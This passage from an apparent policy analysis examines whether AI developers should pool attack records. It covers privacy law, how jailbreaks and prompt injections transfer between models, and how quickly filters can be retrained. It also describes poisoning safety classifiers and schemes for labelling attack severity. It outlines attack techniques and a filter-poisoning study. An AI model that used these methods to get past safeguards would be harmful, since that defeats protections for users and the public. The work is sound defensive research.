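The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For Ana's personal account, the developer would be the controller, at least when it decides to share the record. If her employer had bought the assistant for work email, the employer would normally be the controller and the developer would be its "processor", working on the employer's instructions. A processor that sent the email to a rival for its own reasons would exceed those instructions.

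A controller needs a legal ground for processing personal data. The developer can't easily ask Ana's sister for consent, so it would probably rely on "legitimate interests". The developer would then have to identify a genuine interest, show that sharing is necessary to serve it, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

A legitimate interest is easy to find, because the GDPR's preamble recognises network security as one, and an injection that steals mail threatens it. The preamble fits Luis's jailbreak less well, but preventing a nerve agent attack is plainly a serious interest too. Sharing Ana's whole record is harder to justify as necessary, because the delivery notice alone would be enough. The balancing test also depends on what people could reasonably expect. Ana might expect the developer to study an attack on her account, but her sister would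 hardly expect the diagnosis to reach a second AI company.

The other main rules lead to similar results:

- **Purpose limitation** stops a company from reusing data in a way that is incompatible with the reason it collected the data. Using Ana's record to repair her assistant is close to the original purpose. Helping a competitor protect its own customers is further away, and using the record to catch people who copy models is further still.
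- **Minimisation** means using no more personal data than the purpose requires, so the developer should send the notice and keep the rest. The 2015 American Act contains a looser version of this duty.
- **Sensitive data**, such as the diagnosis, needs a special exception, and legitimate interests isn't one. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on using such data covers a whole set that a company collects together without being able to separate it, even if only one item is sensitive.

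Unlike Ana's record, Luis's may fall under the GDPR's tight restrictions on private companies' use of data about criminal offences. Whether a developer's suspicion counts as such data is debatable, but a shared list of people suspected of making nerve agents is close to what the restrictions are meant to prevent.

Ana can ask for a copy of her record and, in some circumstances, have it erased. If the developer erased it, it would normally have to tell every company that had received the record, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort. Her sister has the same rights but no reason to use them, because she doesn't know the record exists. Each additional company that holds a copy makes these rights harder to use.

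### When a record stops being personal data

A company has none of these duties if the data isn't personal, so a developer might replace the names in Ana's record with codes and keep the key to itself. The Court of Justice ruled on this practice, called pseudonymisation, in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they deserved compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with a code in place of each name. Several people complained that the board had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor agreed with them. A lower court annulled his decision, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

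The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), its press release on the case, sets out three holdings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so nobody has to analyse its purpose or effect to establish the link.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. The SRB had the key, so the comments remained personal data in its hands, but they might not have been personal data for Deloitte.
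- The SRB had to tell people about possible recipients when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, but the Court noted that the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way. Under the last holding, a developer that plans to share records must tell its users from the start, even if it intends to remove their names first.

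The holding about Deloitte may help developers less than they hope. The Court required that the recipient be unable to undo the pseudonymisation or to identify people by other means, such as checking against other data. Deloitte was an auditor with a set of comments, whereas Google runs one of the world's largest email services and so may already store the message from Ana's sister. If the text of that message remained in the record, Google could in principle find the original by searching for a sentence from it.

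Google could answer that such a search would be illegal, and the Court does allow companies to disregard a way of identifying people that the law forbids. But under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only support technical protection. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody will bother to identify people, because motives change and accidents happen.

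Anonymity is even harder to achieve when recipients can pass records on. Suppose Anthropic sends the coded record to a small developer that can't identify anyone. If the small developer is reasonably likely to pass it to Google, and Google may be able to identify Ana's sister, the EDPB would treat the record as personal data for that transfer, and indirectly for the small developer too. In a pool where members can forward records, every member's duties could therefore depend on how much the best-informed member knows about the public.

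Under the Board's test, a company can identify someone without knowing their name if it can distinguish them from others and so treat them differently. In one of the Board's examples, several websites give an advertising company codes derived from visitors' devices, and the company uses the codes to decide which adverts each visitor sees. The visitors are identifiable even though the company doesn't have their names. A signal that lets OpenAI recognise and block an attacker whom Anthropic has already seen would work similarly. A general description of a jailbreak usually won't be personal data, but records that help to catch individual attackers are likely to be, because they are useful for distinguishing one person from others.

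These guidelines are still a draft. The Board took comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*.

### The Frontier Model Forum's privacy notice

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its *Privacy Notice* that the information members share may include personal data "in limited circumstances", though most of it is technical and doesn't relate to individuals. The examples are online identifiers, "information about the user prompts and model output", and limited usage details, such as timestamps linked to suspected misuse.

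The phrase about prompts could mean a summary, such as "the user asked about nerve agents", or the user's exact words. A cautious reader would assume that it allows exact words, since the notice doesn't rule them out and members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. But many of those jailbreaks may have come from paid testers or public forums, so the exchanges don't show that the companies have shared their customers' conversations.

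For people in Europe, the Forum may rely on legitimate interests as its legal ground for the exchange. That ground is plausible for a jailbreak with no personal details, but it would be much harder to defend for Ana's inbox. The notice doesn't explain how the Forum balances its interests against those of someone like Ana's sister. The Forum is based in the United States and mainly uses data centres there. For transfers from Europe, it uses approved methods such as standard contractual clauses, which commit the recipient to European privacy standards.

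Safeguards and confidentiality obligations are supposed to restrict members' use of the personal data they receive to AI safety and security. But under a general clause in the notice, the Forum will also disclose personal data if it thinks this necessary to protect anyone's "rights or property", including by enforcing agreements. Such clauses are common in privacy notices, and the Forum may have written this one with its website in mind. Read literally, however, it could cover a member's complaint that somebody had broken the member's terms of service by copying a model.

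The notice sets no fixed period for deleting personal data, which the Forum keeps for as long as it needs it for the exchange, legal duties, disputes and "other legitimate and lawful purposes". People can ask to see or erase their data, but the Forum may refuse if it can't confirm that the data is theirs. Someone whose prompt arrived without a name would have trouble proving it was hers. She would also need to know the Forum existed, and few chatbot users do.

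### Proposed changes to EU law

The European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under that definition, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. This could have helped a developer more than the *SRB* ruling in arguing that coded attack records fell outside the GDPR.

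In a joint opinion in February 2026, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, which they thought went beyond the Court's rulings and would seriously weaken protection. They also objected to letting the Commission alone decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposed changing the definition, Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

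On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their own position, which keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) identifies this provision as a new Article 25a and considers it to reflect the *SRB* ruling. On that reading, it would change little for shared attack records. The Paypers, drawing on criticism from noyb, instead describes the text as narrowing the definition, so that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Companies could treat much more data as exempt even if the definition stayed the same, so much depends on the new article's final wording.

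Another clause could help developers even when the data is clearly personal. According to noyb, the member states would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the changes more mildly, as clarifying the legal grounds while keeping safeguards. The package would also allow some use of sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems. A developer might argue that this covers training a safety classifier on Ana's record, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers giving the record to a competitor.

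The member states would also require companies to report a data breach to regulators only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would extend the deadline for reporting from 72 hours to 96. Regulators would then hear about fewer leaks from a shared pool, and might hear about them later.

None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate a final text. Parliament had not adopted its position when the member states agreed on theirs.

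### Limits in American law

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The closest federal rule for private messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which forbids companies that offer certain communication and storage services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' messages. The act has several exceptions. A company can disclose a message with the consent of the sender or a recipient, or when it needs to do so to provide the service or protect its own rights or property. It can also disclose a message to a government body in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury.

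If the Act applied to Ana's assistant, her consent would be enough to release the message from her sister, because Ana received it. European law gives the sister much more control. Without consent, the Act would probably let the developer show the record to a contractor investigating the attack, since that protects the developer's own service. The developer would have a weaker case for sending the record to a rival to protect the rival's service. If the developer believed that Luis was about to release a nerve agent, the Act's emergency exception would let it tell the FBI but not another AI company.

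It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it with services such as email and remote data storage in mind. For storage and processing services, the protection applies only if the company isn't authorised to access the contents for purposes other than providing those services. A developer whose terms let it train models on users' chats may therefore fall outside that part of the Act, and face fewer limits on disclosing the chats than a developer without that right.

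The Act also restricts information other than content, such as account details, much less, and a company can generally give it to anyone except the government. The 2015 information-sharing law overrides other laws for cyber threat indicators, including their contents, but it is unclear whether a weapons jailbreak counts as such an indicator.

Around 20 states have general privacy laws. California's gives people rights to see and delete their data and to stop companies from selling it. It defines a sale to include an exchange for something valuable other than money, so a lawyer could argue that developers who swap records are selling them. But these laws generally make allowances for security work, and a narrow exchange of attack records has a good chance of qualifying.

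A company's own promises may restrict it more. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that breaks its privacy policy, and a corporate customer can sue a developer that breaks their contract. These limits are only as strict as the promises, and a developer can usually write new terms for future conversations.

### How long developers keep conversations

A developer can share only what it still has. Consumer terms from 2025 show how much the periods vary:

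| Service | Ordinary chats | Chats that get special treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI needs them for security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Up to two years for flagged chats, and seven for the safety scores |
| Gemini | 18 months by default, which the user can change | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

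Under Anthropic's terms, a false alarm can greatly reduce an innocent user's privacy. If she has opted out of training and deletes her chats, Anthropic removes most of them within a month, but it could keep a wrongly flagged chat for two years. Anthropic has a good reason to keep flagged chats longer, since investigators may need months to connect them with other attempts. It would be fairer to delete a flagged chat promptly once a reviewer has found it harmless.

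Zero data retention protects users best, but developers offer it mainly to business customers. Someone who discusses her illness with a chatbot through an ordinary account usually gets less protection than a company that uses the same model to write adverts.

### The ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit has shown how other people can obtain stored conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its enterprise and education customers or those with zero data retention. The order's requirement to preserve new logs ended that September.

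In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The recipients had to keep the conversations confidential, but millions of people had used ChatGPT without expecting that a newspaper's lawyers could read their chats.

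The orders support the fear that stored conversations will be put to new uses. If six developers held copies of the same records, litigants could seek them from six companies, and a user who deleted her chat at one could not be sure the others had deleted it.

But the orders also expose a weakness in the argument for leaving data where it is. Only OpenAI held these conversations, and that did not keep them private. The customers with zero data retention were safer because OpenAI had not stored their conversations. A developer that takes its users' privacy seriously should therefore delete far more of what it collects, as well as refusing to share it. It could still keep the hidden instructions from Ana's delivery notice, which are the part that other developers need.

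## Does another developer's attack data improve defences?

Sharing an attack record, even with the private parts removed, is worthwhile only if it helps the company that receives it. For that, the attack has to work on more than one developer's model, since Google gains nothing by blocking a jailbreak that could only fool Claude. A filter trained on the record also has to stop reworded versions, because a determined attacker will change a prompt once it stops working. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole process, from one company's logs to another company's filter.

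### Transfer between models

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to search automatically for strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots, whose internals the researchers couldn't see. The strings often looked like gibberish, so a developer could catch many of them by blocking improbable text. Later methods produce fluent prompts that pass this check.

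The best recent figures are for prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model do something harmful without giving the user any sign of it. The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

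| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat a strong model usually beat weaker ones too, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely work on the strongest. Only 44 attacks in the set had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, so the top row is based on a small sample. Contestants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have raised the transfer rates. But many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so a transfer rate of 50% is stronger evidence of transfer than it would be if every repeat had succeeded.

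If this pattern holds for other attacks, a company with weak safeguards would gain a lot from Anthropic's records, and Anthropic would gain much less in return. The company with the most useful records would therefore have the least to gain from sharing them. The contest didn't fix this, because its organisers gave each company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. OpenAI, for example, did not receive the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Only Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got the full set.

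Jailbreaks show a similar divide. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the main models of four companies in June and July 2026. The team, led by Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

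| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 chosen jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Grok and Gemini faced the same 500 selected jailbreaks. Since 385 were universal on one model and 231 on the other, at least 116 must have been universal on both, though perhaps for different kinds of request. The true counts are probably higher, because in a check against human judgement the automated graders missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and rarely counted a failed one as successful. Claude and GPT, which had no universal jailbreaks in this test, may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The team left out methods that keep adjusting an attack in response to the model's answers, which can work better against strong defences.

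Timm and colleagues adapted published prompts instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. They think the underlying mechanism is what transfers. If they are right, a recipient needs to understand how an attack works, and a block list of exact prompts will help little.

The leaderboard also weakens the case for sharing, because SpaceXAI and Google needed better safeguards more than Anthropic's attack records. They could have found most of these techniques in public sources, and according to Timm and colleagues, they could have prevented the failures with publicly described defences that other companies already use.

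### What predicts transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict which jailbreaks will transfer from one model to another. They applied 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests and ran each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on each of 20 open-weight models. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average score there, and counted it as succeeding on another model if the best of its ten answers there scored at least 0.5.

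They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If G and G′ are the sets of pairings that this produces for the two models, their similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is the number of pairings the models have in common, divided by the number that occur in either. Identical models score 1, and models with no pairing in common score 0.

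Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to succeed on another, and strength predicted transfer better when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them. If Moonshot copied Claude, as Anthropic alleges, Moonshot's attack records may be unusually useful to Anthropic, though Anthropic is very unlikely to receive them.

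How well an attack transfers doesn't always depend on how similar the models are. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) reports no notable drop in success when one kind of multi-message attack was moved from the model it was built on to others. Angell and colleagues also tested models without the separate classifiers that protect commercial services. Their similarity measure requires access to a model's internals, so OpenAI couldn't use it to compare GPT with Claude. Two companies could more easily exchange a few dozen attacks and see how many work.

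### Learning from a few examples

A filter may miss most attacks of a kind it was not trained on. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, Meta's freely available safety classifier, blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain language, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of attacks that used three jailbreak techniques absent from its training.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested how quickly a filter can catch up. They used six jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o, each with a version of Llama Guard checking the user's prompts. Their best method worked as follows:

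1. The researchers took one successful example of each strategy.
2. A language model summarised how the example worked and wrote similar attacks with other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The researchers retrained the filter on these variants, together with harmless messages from WildChat.
4. They tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on modified versions that it had not seen, some with misspelled or translated words.

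The attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% for the familiar versions and 93.6% for the modified ones. A 93.6% fall would cut a success rate of 50% to about 3%. Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks in the two tests combined still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when they trained it on all the variants. A simpler defence based on telltale patterns in the text worked well against familiar attacks but much worse against modified ones.

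These results are impressive, but the modified attacks resembled ones the filter had already seen, so the test doesn't cover a completely new technique. The researchers adjusted the filter to keep refusals of harmless messages close to their earlier level, and refusals rose only slightly. However, the harmless test messages came from WildChat too, which the researchers think partly explains the good result. They used a version with inappropriate content removed, so it probably contained few of the borderline requests that a filter is most likely to get wrong.

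If one example per technique is enough, developers don't need to exchange whole logs. Anthropic could send OpenAI six prompts, after rewriting them so that no customer's words remained. But the experiment didn't compare attacks collected from a developer's own system with attacks collected from another developer's, so it supports sharing only if attacks on one system also work on the other.

Newer systems also update themselves as attacks change. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches public datasets and research papers, for instance every week or month. Of these systems, it comes closest to learning from other developers' data, but it chooses datasets partly by popularity, which is weak evidence that their labels are correct. The filter in *Yesterday’s Shield, Today’s Spear* (2026) learns from the live traffic of the service it protects and has gone through six rounds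 of updates.

*DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter trained on attacks from an automated attacker that keeps developing new ones. Its developers report that it caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, though Young's experiments with safety classifiers showed that good scores on public tests can mislead. A company that can generate realistic attacks has less need for a rival's records, so anyone arguing for pooling attack data has to show that real attacks improve a filter in ways that synthetic ones don't.

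### The Fable 5 classifier

The clearest public case of one developer's finding improving another's defences is Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 after the report from Amazon's researchers. By Anthropic's own measurement, the new classifier has a block rate of over 99%. In the few remaining cases, the company says, the model may provide information, but too little detail to help an attacker. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found them "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers both versions, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier added. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a success rate for variations on the technique.

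Amazon's researchers had attacked Fable 5 itself. The episode is therefore good evidence that an outside report can lead to a quick fix, but it doesn't show that an attack recorded on one of Amazon's own models would have helped Anthropic.

### Labels and false refusals

Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, but outside tests give some idea of how often Fable 5's safeguards as a whole interfere. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

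Records from another company could make this problem worse, because companies have good reasons to classify different requests as attacks. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but would prefer to let it find easier ones. Suppose Anthropic labels a request to find a very obscure bug as an attack. A developer whose weaker model could never find that bug would gain no safety by training its filter on the label, and might block programmers who were checking their own code.

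Labels also go out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote its biology classifier's rules and retrained it to allow more harmless requests. If another company had copied the old labels, its filter might still block questions that Fable 5 now answers. These arguments are based on how the safeguards work, and nobody seems to have measured how many refusals imported labels cause.

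*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone deliberately plants misleading records in the training data for Rapid Response, an approach the paper reports Anthropic uses in its safeguards. When planted records affected 1% of the training data, the retrained filter refused up to 100% of harmless requests of a chosen kind, or missed up to 96% of attacks. A filter retrained on clean records refused almost none of the harmless exam questions in the same test. An honest labelling mistake would rarely do as much damage, but a pool makes sabotage more rewarding, because a planted record that one member accepts could reach every member's filter. Recipients can reduce the risk by labelling records under their own rules and checking a retrained filter on many kinds of harmless request before they use it.

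A correctly labelled attack may still be the wrong kind for the recipient. Dziemian and colleagues report that, in the contest, the techniques that worked best on assistants with tools such as email were mostly different from those that worked best on coding assistants. The recipient also needs the right form of record. A filter that checks answers must be trained on answers, so a pool of prompts would be of little use, and a system that detects suspicious accounts needs account histories, which are much harder to share.

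### Adaptation and common failure

Attackers change their methods when a filter blocks them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at Britain's AI Security Institute, Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, with more sophisticated attacks following better defences. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a later paper from the institute, introduces an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Training on old attacks is useful because it makes new ones harder to find, but it won't stop a skilled attacker indefinitely.

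Peng and colleagues argue that learning from observed attacks suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to notice and respond. If a single answer could cause a disaster, improving a filter after the first successful attack is too late. Sharing data helps more in that case, because OpenAI may be able to improve its filter using an attack that happened at Anthropic, but it can't prevent the harm that attack has already caused.

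Companies that train on the same data may also make the same mistakes. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum's exchange adopted one filter, an attacker who found a gap in it could get past all six. Angell and colleagues' finding that similar models share weaknesses gives this concern some support, but their study compared models rather than filters. Nobody appears to have tested whether sharing attack records makes separate filters miss the same attacks.

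The differences between today's models also protect the public less than they might seem to. In the prompt injection contest, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across nine models from several companies. Timm and colleagues also point out that someone refused by one model can try others until one helps. The risk that defences will fail together is therefore a good reason to share attack records instead of finished filters, and for each company to keep adding attacks from its own testers, but it is a weak reason for Google to leave a known jailbreak working on Gemini.

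### A study that would settle the matter

Suppose OpenAI gives Google its attack records up to 1 March. Google trains one copy of a filter on its own records, a second on its own records plus OpenAI's, and a third on its own records plus as many public or synthetic attacks as OpenAI supplied. The third copy is a control, because almost any extra data might help. Google then tests all three on attacks that reach its services after 1 March, counting a prompt and its reworded versions as one attack.

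Google would have to count the harmless requests refused as well as the attacks blocked, since a filter that refuses everything stops every attack. The simplest way is to set each copy of the filter to refuse the same share of harmless requests, say one in 1,000, and compare how many attacks each copy blocks. The harmless requests should include difficult cases from real traffic, such as authorised security testing and hospital research. Reviewers would also have to search for attacks that every copy missed, or the test would cover only attacks that some filter could catch. Testers who know about the new filter should also try to get past it.

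The companies should then repeat the study in the other direction, because Google's records may help OpenAI much less. If OpenAI's records helped Google block 30 more of 200 later attacks than synthetic examples did, a narrow exchange would be much easier to defend against privacy objections. If the synthetic examples worked just as well, there would be little reason to send users' conversations to a competitor.

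The Forum's members could do this without showing each other any harmless traffic, and could publish only the totals. The Forum says its exchange has improved their safeguards, but it hasn't published such a comparison. Britain's institute and CAISI could run a smaller version sooner, using prompt injections, because they already have the full data from the contest. The contest's organisers hope to update the results every quarter through further contests, which would supply the later attacks.

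## Can developers agree on how to classify attacks?

To run such a study, OpenAI and Google would first have to agree on which records count as the same attack, and they would want to know which attacks matter most. Developers label attacks by how they work, what harm they make possible, and how severe they are. They can agree on one of these labels and still disagree on the others.

In an invented record, a user tells a chatbot that he teaches computer security, works up to his request over eight messages, and writes the crucial part in another language. The model then writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a booking system that many hospitals use. The flaw is already public, and other chatbots will write the same exploit for anyone who asks.

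The technique combines a cover story, gradual escalation and translation. The harm is help with breaking into computers. The severity is low because the user could have got the same code elsewhere. Each of these labels can change while the others stay the same.

| Change to the record | Technique | Harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks about a nerve agent instead | Same | Chemical weapons | Probably much higher |
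| The user gets the exploit with one machine-generated string of characters | Different | Same | Slightly higher if the string is easy to reuse |
| No other chatbot or tool can produce the exploit | Same | Same | Much higher |

An engineer who trains filters mostly needs to know an attack's technique, while a manager deciding whom to alert overnight needs to know its severity. If Anthropic told OpenAI only that it had found a "serious cyber jailbreak", OpenAI's engineers would have almost no information they could use to train a filter.

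### Four ways to label a technique

OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications in both its 2023 and 2025 lists, and counts jailbreaking as one form of it, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The 2025 taxonomy (AI 100-2) from NIST, the American standards institute, sorts attacks by how the attacker reaches the model and what the attacker wants. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, which catalogues the steps in attacks on AI systems, so one incident can get several labels. Hong and colleagues sorted the methods in their 272 studies by mechanism and gave each method every label that applied.

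Here is roughly where the teacher's jailbreak would go in each scheme, next to the delivery notice with hidden instructions in Ana's inbox.

| Scheme | The teacher's jailbreak | The delivery notice |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Direct prompting attack that enables misuse | Indirect prompt injection that threatens privacy |
| MITRE ATLAS | Direct prompt injection, leading to a jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection, followed by an attempt to steal data |
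| Hong and colleagues | Intent concealment, gradual escalation and obfuscation | An approximate fit under attacks that exploit gaps in defences |

OWASP's broad class makes sense for people who build applications, since they should distrust any text that reaches the model. It is much less useful in a shared pool, because software can convert Hong's three labels into OWASP's one, but nobody can tell from the label "prompt injection" whether the user or someone else wrote the text.

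Even two detailed schemes can classify the same attack differently. Hong and colleagues point out that another review files each attack under its dominant mechanism. Anyone using that method on the teacher's jailbreak would have to decide whether his cover story or his patience contributed more to its success, and two sensible people could disagree. Allowing several labels avoids the problem, but then an attack with three labels is counted in three totals.

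Those totals can mislead too. Hong's team found that a single method could make one category of attack look more effective than another. When they left that method out, the order reversed. So if a developer reports role-play as its biggest problem, the cause may be one unusually effective prompt.

The categories also change as attackers invent new methods. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, plans to revise its jailbreak taxonomy periodically while keeping it stable enough for comparisons over time. Those aims conflict because each revision makes new counts harder to compare with earlier ones. At a minimum, every label should include the version of the scheme used to assign it.

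Developers could avoid much of the disagreement over labels by sharing the facts behind them: who wrote the hostile text, how it reached the model, how many messages the attack took, which languages it used and which tools the model could operate. Anthropic and OpenAI could then each apply their own labels. They are more likely to agree that a conversation had eight messages than that its dominant mechanism was escalation.

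### What counts as a harmful request

The technique labels reveal little about what an attacker obtained. NIST's category of misuse, for instance, could cover both nerve agents and spam.

Anthropic's list for Fable 5 is much more specific about cyber harms. The company prohibits writing malware because malware helps attackers far more than defenders. It treats exploit development as high-risk dual use and considers analysing someone else's malware benign. Scams that involve no malware fall outside its cyber categories. Another developer might count these scams as cyberattacks, and the two companies would then report different totals even if their users behaved identically.

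Anthropic's label for a request to find a vulnerability depends on what other models can find, so the boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests can move without Anthropic changing anything. If Google released a better model tomorrow, some of Fable 5's high-risk requests would become low-risk. This kind of harm label already includes a judgement about severity, and that judgement depends on when the request was labelled.

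### How often labellers agree

High agreement within one team may mean only that its members share a definition. The three people who checked Shen and colleagues' forum prompts worked together on a simple question and agreed very well, but Piet's team still had to relabel the jailbreaks in that collection.

Severity is harder to agree on. The usual scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. In 2023, Julia Wunder and colleagues published a survey of 196 CVSS users. In a follow-up, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 gave different severity ratings from before. They had detailed instructions and years of shared practice to guide them, so a new scale for jailbreaks will probably produce at least as much disagreement at first.

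Developers could measure the disagreement cheaply by labelling the same 200 records without seeing each other's answers. The raw percentage would flatter them, because two companies that put most records in one class will often agree by luck. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two companies label the same records "severe" or "not severe", and each labels 70% of them "not severe". They would agree on 58% of the records (0.7² + 0.3²) by chance. If they agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That would be too low for one company to rely on the other's labels when deciding what to fix first.

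### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after the dispute that took Fable 5 offline. It is working on the scale with partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme with other companies. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is 4, for help that matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and could have severe consequences. A jailbreak that produces many useless answers among the good ones scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.
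- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) contrasts a jailbreak that needs an expert with one that somebody can build into a reliable tool.
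- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak receives the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, can score 0.

The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

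Graders may raise the result but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

Mitchell (2026) reports examples of Anthropic's ratings in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a demonstration of a common database attack that anyone can find in tutorials gets CJS-0.

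Adding up the scores can rank an attack that gives little help above one that gives a great deal. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A secret technique that took great skill to use and found one devastating vulnerability would total 4, while a public prompt that gave novices a little help with many tasks could total 13. A grader can correct for this by raising the first score, but nobody can lower the second, even if the help is barely worth having.

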